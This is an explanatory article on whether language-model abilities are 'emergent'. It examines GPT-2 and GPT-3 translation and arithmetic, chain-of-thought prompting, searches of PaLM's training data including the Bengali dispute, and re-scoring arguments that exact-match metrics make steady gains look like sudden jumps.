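# Emergence in AI capability research: from arithmetic and translation to backtracking and autonomous research

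## What "emergent" means, and what would count as evidence for it

Developers train large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to predict text, and find out what else the models can do only by testing them. Researchers have called an ability emergent if nobody designed it in, or if weaker models gave no sign of it. These definitions are not equivalent, but the same paper often uses both. Governments also have a stake in emergence. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that an ability such as finding and exploiting software flaws would be harder to handle if it arrived suddenly than if it came by predictable steps.

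Researchers have called several abilities "emergent" over the years. The first were translation and arithmetic, with OpenAI's models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). Around 2022 attention moved to prompted reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", before it answers. In 2024 and 2025 it moved to backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. The most recent, in 2026, is autonomous research, meaning scientific or engineering work that AI systems carry out with little human help.

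### How a language model learns, and how researchers score it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The parameters start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over a very large collection of text. Programmers specify how the network learns but do not enter facts or skills by hand.

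A model with only this training is a base model. Developers usually train it further on instructions, conversations or problems with checkable answers, a stage called post-training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from the first stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. An ability in a recent model may therefore come from either stage.

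The measure of success at next-token prediction is the loss. For each token in a text, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really followed, and compute −ln *p*. The training loss is the average over all *N* tokens of the training text:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the *i*-th token, and a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probability were one half, the loss would be about 0.69. The same average on text held out from training is the log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity. The perplexities in these two examples would be 4 and 2, as though the model were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

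Loss falls in a regular way as developers increase scale, meaning the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training), the number of parameters and the amount of data. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that curves of loss against scale span more than seven orders of magnitude. But we can't tell from a loss of 1.39 whether a model can add, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Under multiple-choice scoring, guessing among four options earns 25% on average. Exact match is stricter and counts an answer only if every token is right. Researchers often test base models with few-shot prompting, in which they place a few solved examples before the new problem and let the model continue the text, without changing its parameters.

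A scaling curve plots the benchmark score against scale. Each point is a separate model, and the horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so equal steps multiply the scale by equal factors. Wei and colleagues put training compute on that axis. They explain that parameter counts give similarly shaped curves because compute and parameters increase roughly in proportion in most model families. They left out the amount of data because in many families, models of every size train on the same number of examples.

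### From physics to language models

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the term "emergent" to the writer George Henry Lewes in 1877. Machine-learning papers more often start from the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972), which never uses the word. Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys a few simple laws, but he denied that someone who knew those laws could derive the behavior of large systems from them, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". His most striking example was superconductivity, which physicists explained thirty years after they had all the fundamental laws they needed to do so.

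Anderson's examples also include a new property that appears gradually across a series of molecules, even though the first and last differ in kind. The pyramid-shaped ammonia molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still and has no measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts.

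*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) discusses models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. It uses "emergence" to mean that a system's behavior "is implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". This definition concerns how the behavior arose, not size or speed. Bommasani and colleagues apply it even to the machine learning of the 1990s, in which, they say, the way to perform a task emerged from examples. CSET notes that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense. Bommasani and colleagues make a larger claim about GPT-3, one that covers what people expected as well as how the model was trained. They say its capacity to perform a task from a description in the prompt was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

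Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the definition fitted self-organizing systems better than emergence. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he drew on Anderson to define emergence as a qualitative change in behavior that comes from varying a quantity, such as ice melting when the temperature rises. A few months later, in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he used "emergence" for any qualitative change that arises from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only for sharp changes.

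Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt, in which "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". For language models, they defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". Berti and colleagues call this narrower definition the most used in the academic literature.

In the text around that sentence, Wei and colleagues add that performance on a scaling curve stays near random up to a critical threshold and then rises well above random. They call this a phase transition, which erases Steinhardt's distinction. They also say that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that pre-training, the first stage of training, did not explicitly include the tasks. CSET points out that the one-line definition mentions neither suddenness nor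 unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues plainly mean both. Some later authors have added suddenness to the definition: *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wei and colleagues with the idea of capabilities that "appear suddenly" past a threshold. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) take a stricter usage from the study of complex systems, which requires a new and simpler description of what happens inside the network.

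### Four claims in one word

Calling an ability emergent can mean that it is new, in that weaker models lack it; that it was not trained for; that it appeared abruptly, with most of the gain coming within a small increase in scale; or that it was not predicted. A new ability can still be predictable, because a score can start at zero and rise so evenly that three points are enough to predict the fourth. It therefore does not follow, as Wei and colleagues infer, that extrapolating from smaller models must fail when larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack.

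A hypothetical example shows how much the claims differ. A laboratory trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and tests them on four tasks where guessing scores zero.

| Task | Scores, smallest to largest model | Examples in the training data | Forecast for the largest model | Only claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80% | Many | 80% | New |
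| Reversing sentences | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70% | None | 70% | Not trained for |
| Long division | 30, 31, 32, 90, 91% | Many | 90% | Abrupt |
| Chess puzzles | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80% | Many | 45% | Not predicted |

Long division is the least obvious case. The smallest model already solves three problems in ten, so the ability is not new in the larger models, but nearly all of the improvement comes between the third model and the fourth. The developers expected this because an earlier family of their models had improved sharply at the same point.

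### Evidence for each claim

To show that an ability is new, a researcher has to show that weaker models lack it, which a low score does not quite establish. CSET notes that evaluations can generally show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because someone may later find a better way to draw it out. For example, prompting models to think step by step raised their scores on mathematical tasks with no further training. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, question whether an ability is emergent if smaller models can reach it with extra help. Wei and colleagues partly agree, writing that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and that better data or training methods may bring it to smaller models. An ability is therefore new only relative to particular models tested in a particular way.

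The claim that a model was not trained for an ability can be read weakly or strongly. Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, gives the weak reading in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), where he says that the trainer specified next-word prediction, not the ability. That is true of everything a base model does. On the strong reading, nothing in the training data could have taught the ability, and only a search of the data can support that. Outsiders cannot search the data when a company keeps it secret. In 2023, Rogers and Luccioni knew of no ability that anyone had shown to be emergent in this strong sense. They argue that, even for open models, researchers lacked a method for relating a given output to the amount and kind of evidence in the training text.

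Rogers and Luccioni use chess as an example. ChatGPT could produce plausible-looking, though often illegal, moves, which is unsurprising given how many game transcripts are on the web. Even newly written test questions may closely resemble text in the training data. Rogers and Luccioni cite a finding that about 30% of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training data, and those datasets are much smaller than the text used to train a language model. For recent models, a search for similar material would also have to cover post-training, including the problems that developers rewarded the model for solving.

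Scaling curves can help show whether an ability appears abruptly, but only if they have enough points. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and a curve through three points cannot show whether a score jumped or rose gradually between the last two. Rogers and Luccioni expect that models of intermediate size would reveal a smooth transition. Wei grants that this is reasonable in theory, since one extra parameter is unlikely to take a model from 50% to 90%. He replies that the score is still flat below some size and rises above it, with no sign of the rise in the flat part. This supports the claim that the rise is hard to predict, but leaves open how steep it is.

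The shape of a curve also depends on the scoring rule. Under exact match, a sum with one wrong digit gets the same score as gibberish, so steady improvement in digit accuracy may not show up until late. The horizontal axis matters too. If a company releases one model a year, each with ten times the compute of the last, an ability that grows steadily with compute can look sudden to the public.

Evidence about whether capabilities can be predicted has to come from forecasts made in advance. CSET reports on forecasting competitions that Steinhardt has run for several years with real money at stake. In 2021, the forecasters dramatically underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, but their 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. Some of the surprise was therefore due to the forecasters.

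The strength of the evidence that an ability is unpredictable also depends on how hard people tried to predict it. Wei notes that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, while other behaviors could not be predicted even from models with half the compute. Rogers and Luccioni consider the comparison unequal because OpenAI's developers knew their target beforehand and optimized for predictable scaling, whereas the unpredictable results came from evaluations nobody had planned for, in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 benchmarks. Researchers have since found smoother measures that account for some of the jumps, but these fits don't count as forecasts because, as CSET observes, researchers devised the measures only after seeing the jumps. Showing that an ability could not have been predicted, rather than that nobody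 had predicted it, would require serious forecasts, written down before training, to fail repeatedly.

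## Scaling curves and training data: translation, arithmetic and prompted reasoning, 2019–2022

### Translation

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI speculated that a large enough language model would learn to perform many tasks demonstrated in ordinary text, because doing so improves its predictions. For example, a web page may quote a French sentence and then give it in English, and a model that can translate will predict the English words better than one that can't. The team tested this idea with GPT-2 on translation, question answering and summarization, among other tasks.

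Their training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 8 million documents totaling 40 gigabytes. They removed pages that were not in English. To test translation, they gave the model pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign, and took the next sentence it generated as the translation. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one.

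GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU when translating English into French, slightly worse than an earlier method that substituted one word at a time. From French into English it scored 11.5, which beat several earlier systems trained without translated sentence pairs, but the best system of that kind scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 did even this well, because they thought they had filtered French out of the training text. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in it, or 0.025% of the total. Earlier researchers had commonly used about 500 times as much French to build translation systems without sentence pairs.

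The remaining text included translations. Radford and colleagues print several examples, including a politician's sentence in French followed by "which translates as" and the English version. The researchers hypothesized that a model would learn to translate from passages like these, even though nobody had chosen them to teach translation.

OpenAI included more non-English text in GPT-3's training data, where it made up 7% of the words. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The largest scored 21.2 BLEU on French-to-English translation when the prompt only described the task (zero-shot prompting), 33.7 with one solved example and 39.2 with 64. A single example can't teach a model French, so it probably helped by making clear what the model was supposed to produce.

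Brown and colleagues report that translation improved smoothly with model size for every language pair. The one break is between the two smallest models. From Romanian into English, with examples in the prompt, the score jumped from 1.25 to 20.7, then climbed gradually to 39.5 as models grew larger.

### Arithmetic

Brown and colleagues also gave the eight models ten kinds of arithmetic problem, including addition and subtraction with two to five digits. For each kind, they generated 2,000 random problems, such as 98 plus 45, included 50 solved examples in the prompt, and scored the answers by exact match. The table shows some of the results alongside those for Romanian.

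| Test, with solved examples in the prompt | 125 million parameters | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 1.25 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 39.5 |
| Two-digit addition (% right) | 2.00 | 8.90 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition (% right) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 8.40 | 80.4 |
| Two-digit multiplication (% right) | 1.35 | 4.25 | 6.10 | 7.05 | 29.2 |

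GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition stays below 1% up to 6.7 billion parameters and reaches 80% at 175 billion. Most of that rise falls between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the curve can't show how sudden it was because OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between those sizes. This thirteenfold gap is the widest in the series; the two steps before it in the table are about twofold. Critics later argued that exact-match scoring had made the jump look sharper than it was.

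The model size at which accuracy rises sharply also depends on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 15.4% of the two-digit additions with no examples, 73.0% with one, but only 55.5% with fifty. With one example, accuracy rises most steeply between 6.7 billion parameters (19.6%) and 13 billion, one model size earlier than with no examples.

Accuracy on two-digit addition rose sharply one model size earlier than accuracy on three-digit addition. Subtraction followed the same order, with the largest model scoring 98.9% on two-digit problems and 94.2% on three-digit ones. That model also solved about a quarter of the four-digit additions and subtractions and a tenth of the five-digit ones, so a forecaster might reasonably have expected a larger model to do better on both.

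A model could score well on arithmetic by memorizing a table of sums. To check for this, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems in their test, written either in symbols or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like a calculation error than a memory error.

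This is good evidence that GPT-3 had not memorized most of the three-digit answers. It is weaker evidence about two-digit sums, which the search did not cover. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a large part of the web might well include most of their sums. The search would also have missed sums laid out in other ways, such as in columns or tables.

### The cases collected in 2022

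By 2022, researchers could compare many more scaling curves. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of 204 tasks, included arithmetic, unscrambling words, turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling and answering questions in Persian. Researchers had run several families of models on the same tasks, producing a scaling curve for each family.

Wei and colleagues based their survey on published results and trained no new models. They collected cases in which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones scored above it, and noted the smallest model that succeeded in each. Their curves for few-shot prompting came from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

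| Ability | Model family | Smallest successful model (parameters) | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
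| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging a word's meaning in context (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

A threshold in this table is only as precise as the spacing between the models tested. It also marks the first sign of an ability, when performance may still be poor. At GPT-3's threshold for three-digit addition, 13 billion parameters, the model got 8.4% of the additions right.

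The thresholds also differed between model families. On the BIG-Bench arithmetic task, GPT-3's score rose above zero at about 2 × 10²² training operations and LaMDA's at about 10²³, five times as many. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, even though it used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data, with more code and more languages, and that splitting numbers into digits may have helped. For the Persian questions, a model needed both PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters.

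The Word in Context benchmark supports the claim that such abilities are hard to predict. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, suspected that the problem was its design, which reads text only from left to right, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM later succeeded with the left-to-right design, though only at 540 billion parameters, which showed that the change they proposed was not necessary.

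We can't tell from the list how common such jumps are, because Wei and colleagues chose its cases for the shape of their curves. They mention other tasks on which performance improved smoothly and predictably, including TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions on which GPT-3 achieved a record score. On dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still scored no better than chance. Wei and colleagues call these tasks prime candidates for future emergence, though they say some abilities may never appear.

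### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei and colleagues counted some methods, as well as tasks, as emergent. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei had introduced with other researchers earlier in 2022. Suppose the question is how many rolls a baker has left after making 4 trays of 6 and selling 15. In ordinary few-shot prompting, the solved examples show only questions and final answers, so the model has to produce the 9 straight away. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also show the reasoning, and the model follows them by writing that 4 trays of 6 make 24 rolls and that 24 minus 15 is 9.

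The written steps matter because they become part of the text the model uses to predict its next token. When the model has to subtract, the 24 is already in the text. Without the steps, it has to multiply and subtract inside the network before it writes anything. Wei and colleagues point out that a task with many successive steps may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers. Writing the steps down lets the model avoid that limit.

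On math word problems, chain-of-thought prompting began to beat ordinary prompting when LaMDA reached 68 billion parameters. PaLM began to benefit at 62 billion, both on reasoning in several languages and on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. Wei and colleagues also list chain-of-thought prompting without solved examples, which began to help GPT-3 at 175 billion.

Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it brings no improvement, or does harm, until the model is large enough. They compare the model's scores with and without the technique at each size. Although people invented the prompt, the word "emergent" describes the larger models' ability to benefit from writing out their steps, which the smaller models lack.

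However, this capacity does not always require a large model. Other researchers had trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" while adding eight-digit numbers, and this helped models with as few as 40 million parameters. LaMDA needed 1,700 times as many for word problems, though the tasks are too different for the exact ratio to mean much. Small models could evidently use written steps when trained to, but they may have lacked the ability to pick up the procedure from a few examples in a prompt.

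Instruction following also turned out to be possible in smaller models than first reported. In one study, training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. Shortly afterwards, another study found similar behavior in a model with 11 billion parameters and a different design.

### Translated text in PaLM's training data

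All of these abilities were untaught in a weak sense, because the developers had trained the models only to predict the next token. A stronger claim is that the training data contained no examples of them either. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) tested this claim for translation in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* by searching PaLM's training text. The team, which included Google researchers Cherry and Foster, had access to all 780 billion tokens.

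Researchers first ran a program that labels the language of each token to find documents, or pieces of documents, containing both English and one of 44 other languages. These made up 1.4% of the total. The researchers read 100 of the English–French ones, and about 20% contained real translations. The rest included conversations that switched between languages, text that cited names or books in their original language, and web pages with unrelated text in two languages.

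To count translations automatically, Briakou and colleagues used a second program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists in any language. They counted two sentences in different languages as a translated pair if their lists were close enough. They found more than 30 million pairs, with thousands for each of the 44 languages and over a million for each of the most common ones.

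Automatic matching makes mistakes, so they also tested the quality of the pairs. A conventional translation system trained from scratch on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for the same kind of system trained on an equal number of pairs from a standard translation dataset. PaLM's training text therefore happened to contain enough material to train a decent translation system.

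This shows that PaLM could have learned from translated text, but not that it needed to. To test whether such text was necessary, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on text with the same mix of languages as PaLM's. They then trained the models again without the passages containing translations, which made up 0.5% of the training examples. In further runs they also removed the remaining bilingual text, and then everything that was not in English. The table shows average scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

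| Text removed from training | 1 billion parameters (BLEU) | 8 billion parameters (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Passages with translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

When Briakou and colleagues removed the translations, the smaller model lost more than half its score and the larger one lost less than a tenth. So incidental translations explain much of what the smaller model could do, but larger models seem able to learn from weaker evidence. Most surprisingly, a model that had supposedly seen only English scored 17.3, entirely because of languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it learned from foreign text that their filter had missed and from similarities between languages that share a script. GPT-2 had similarly learned some French in 2019 from text that a filter had missed.

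Nobody has run this experiment at PaLM's full size of 540 billion parameters, where the effect might be even smaller. But the search could not find translations of single words or phrases, or translations between two languages other than English, so the reduced training sets still contained some translations the models could learn from.

The search also showed that earlier tests had underestimated PaLM's ability to translate, partly because their prompts sometimes failed to get it to write in the right language. Researchers usually named the target language in English, such as "French:", but Briakou and colleagues found that some translations in the training data followed the language's own name for itself, such as "Français:". When they used these names in prompts without examples, PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%, and its average score for translating out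 of English rose from 31 to 45 on chrF, a measure of character overlap. With five examples in the prompt, the choice of name made no difference.

### Number frequencies and made-up puzzles

Brown and colleagues had searched the training data for whole sums. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) instead counted how often each number occurred. They reasoned that a model that has learned to multiply should do as well with 23 as with 24, even if one number is more common in its training text. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so they used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and did their counts in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte collection on which its developers had trained it.

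They then ranked the numbers by frequency and measured the gap in accuracy between the most and least common:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right on average, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. Accuracy on 24 and 23 differed by more than 20 points. Even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times in the training data. On addition, the model averaged 88.2%, with a gap of 16.8 points. The gaps were wider when Razeghi and colleagues counted how often a number appeared within a few words of the correct answer. The exception was converting decades to years, which only required adding a zero. With eight examples in the prompt, the model was almost perfect on both common and rare numbers.

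Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. Round numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are both common in text and easy to multiply, so people would probably show some of the same gap. Still, the results weaken the earlier argument about memorization. A model can depend on patterns in its training data without having seen the exact sum, so finding few exact sums in the data does not show that the model calculates in a general way. The concern is greater for multiplication than for addition, and addition was GPT-3's most impressive result.

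GPT-J's 88% is also far above the 11.9% that GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter model scored on two-digit addition. Razeghi and colleagues used somewhat easier problems, in which the second number was never above 50, but the difference is large for two models of about the same size. Base models have since improved further. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four with no special training in arithmetic scored at least 98.5% on simple addition and subtraction, and three of those had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Smaller models can therefore learn an ability that in 2020 seemed to need well over 13 billion parameters.

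A model that scores well on addition may not have learned a general procedure for it. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examined how Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 adds numbers of different lengths. The researchers concluded that it had not learned general rules, although they had expected a model that adds well to have done so.

Made-up tasks may give better evidence of an untaught ability than arithmetic does, because the web is less likely to contain examples. Brown and colleagues devised several word puzzles for GPT-3, which they thought were unlikely to occur in the training data, though they said they could not be sure. In one, they inserted a random space or punctuation mark between all the letters of a word and asked for the original. With 100 examples in the prompt, the largest model solved 67.2% and the 13-billion-parameter model 27.3%. With no examples,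 the largest solved only 8.3%, which suggests that it was learning the task from the prompt. The same models almost completely failed to spell words backwards, although that is no harder for a person.

### The dispute over Bengali

In April 2023, the American television program *60 Minutes* presented a much stronger version of the claim that models learn things nobody taught them to a wide audience. It showed a Google system answering questions in Bengali. As BuzzFeed News reported, the correspondent Scott Pelley said the system had "adapted on its own" to a language it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that after very little prompting, "it can now translate all of Bengali." Quartz repeated the claim that the system had taught itself the language.

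The system was PaLM, and its training data included Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Bengali made up 0.026% of the data, according to Google's own paper on PaLM. French made up almost exactly the same share of GPT-2's training text, but PaLM's training data was so large that 0.026% of it is about 200 million tokens. Mitchell said that a model cannot produce well-formed sentences in a language it has never had access to. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it.

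A Google spokesperson, Jason Post, replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said the model had learned only to complete sentences in many languages and had acquired translation and question answering "on its own". This differs from the claim made on television, and it is true on the weak reading. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had gone further when he presented PaLM in 2022, saying that it "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English."

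Briakou and colleagues published their search a month after the broadcast. They found thousands of translated pairs for each of the 44 languages, including Bengali, and concluded that all 44 had at least some examples of translation. Their method is less reliable for less common languages, so some of the Bengali pairs may be errors, but Pichai's statement would be right only if every one of them was an error.

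Their tests also partly answer Bender's second question. They placed Bengali in a group of 29 languages with relatively little training text. On about a thousand sentences from Wikipedia, with five examples in the prompt, PaLM averaged 35.4 BLEU from these languages into English, compared with 40.6 from French, German, Spanish and Italian. Learning to translate fairly well from a small share of its data is a considerable achievement, even though PaLM did not learn a language from nothing.

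### Which claims hold for each ability

Translation was a new ability in the larger GPT-3 models, since the smallest could barely do it, but it improved gradually as size increased further. Nobody deliberately trained the models to translate, but they could learn from examples in their training text. GPT-2's developers had already proposed that a model would learn tasks this way. GPT-2's ability to translate surprised them mainly because they had misjudged how much French was left in the data.

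Three-digit addition was also new in GPT-3's larger models, although much smaller later models managed simple sums. The case that it was untaught is somewhat stronger than for translation, because Brown and colleagues found so few of the exact sums in the training data. But training text is full of arithmetic, and nobody has shown that GPT-3 could have learned to add without it. The scores rose steeply, but they can't establish that the underlying ability appeared abruptly, because there was no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters and partly correct answers received no credit. There is also no record of anyone making a serious forecast of this ability and getting it wrong.

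The case for unpredictability is stronger for chain-of-thought prompting. Anyone who had tried the method only on small models would have seen no benefit and might reasonably have given it up. The benefit appeared only in larger models, at least with prompting alone. The threshold sizes don't show how quickly it grew after that. The models may also have learned to reason in steps from worked solutions, which are common in textbooks and homework forums. Finding out how much these contributed would take a search like the one for translations, followed by the same kind of retraining.

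## Re-scoring the same results: whether the jumps lay in the metric

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition rose steeply with model size, but exact-match scoring gave no credit for answers that were nearly right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules like this can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. The paper disputed claims that abilities appear abruptly and unpredictably, but did not deny that large models can do things that small ones can't.

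### How exact match can produce a jump

The argument starts from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that it follows a power law in the number of parameters, N, where c is a positive constant and α is negative:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Since a token's loss is −ln p, the model's probability p for the correct token is

p = e^(−loss)

If an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then under exact match

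accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L

They compare this with token edit distance, a more forgiving measure that counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the answer. If the model's only errors are substitutions, the average distance is L × (1 − p). The table gives both measures for a five-token answer.

| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
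|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

For a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5 removes 1.5 errors on average, and so does raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. If errors are independent, the first improvement adds only 3 percentage points to the exact-match score, while the second adds 30. On a scaling curve, a model family whose per-token accuracy improved at a constant rate would therefore seem to make almost no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. This effect is stronger for longer answers.

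The formula assumes that all tokens are equally hard and that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say that neither is true. Suppose a model gets four digits of a sum right 95% of the time, but a fifth, which depends on a carry, only 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 80% per digit, so the formula predicts that it will get the whole sum right 33% of the time, but it does so only 16% of the time. When errors occur together, the formula's prediction is too low. A model that gets every digit right in half its answers and every digit wrong in the rest will score 50% on exact match, while the formula predicts 3%. In that case exact match doesn't distort the result, and a jump in the score would reflect a jump in the model's ability.

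### Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers from the four GPT-3 models OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked for products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt, and scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance. As model size increased, exact-match scores jumped when the answer had four or five digits, while scores based on token edit distance improved smoothly. Exact-match accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as p^L predicts.

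However, the four public models did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, the size at which GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition had first begun to climb. Reversing the formula gives an estimate of per-digit accuracy from those older scores. If every answer had three digits, all equally likely to be right, per-digit accuracy would be the cube root of the exact-match score.

| GPT-3 model (parameters) | Three-digit addition, exact match | Implied accuracy per digit |
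|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 11% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 20% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.40% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

The implied accuracy per digit rises less sharply than the exact-match score, but it hardly changes between 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, then doubles by 13 billion. The calculation is rough because some of the sums have four digits and a single GPT-3 token can cover several digits. Still, it suggests that exact-match scoring exaggerated the jump in addition accuracy but didn't create all of it.

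A test with too few questions can also hide small gains. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, so a model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero. The problem is severe under exact match because the chance of getting every token right, p^L, can be tiny. A model with a 0.2 chance of getting each of five tokens right solves one problem in 3,125 on average, and on a test of 2,000 problems it is slightly more likely than not to solve none. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance. This weakens both the claim that the ability was new in the larger models and the claim that it appeared abruptly.

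### BIG-Bench and the vision models

Companies had not released most of the other models with reported emergent abilities, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published results. They took the BIG-Bench cases from a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand and checked which metrics those cases depended on. Only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics produced any emergent abilities, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each metric, because if most tasks used those two, most jumps would fall under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics, and that the jumps did not appear under the other metrics.

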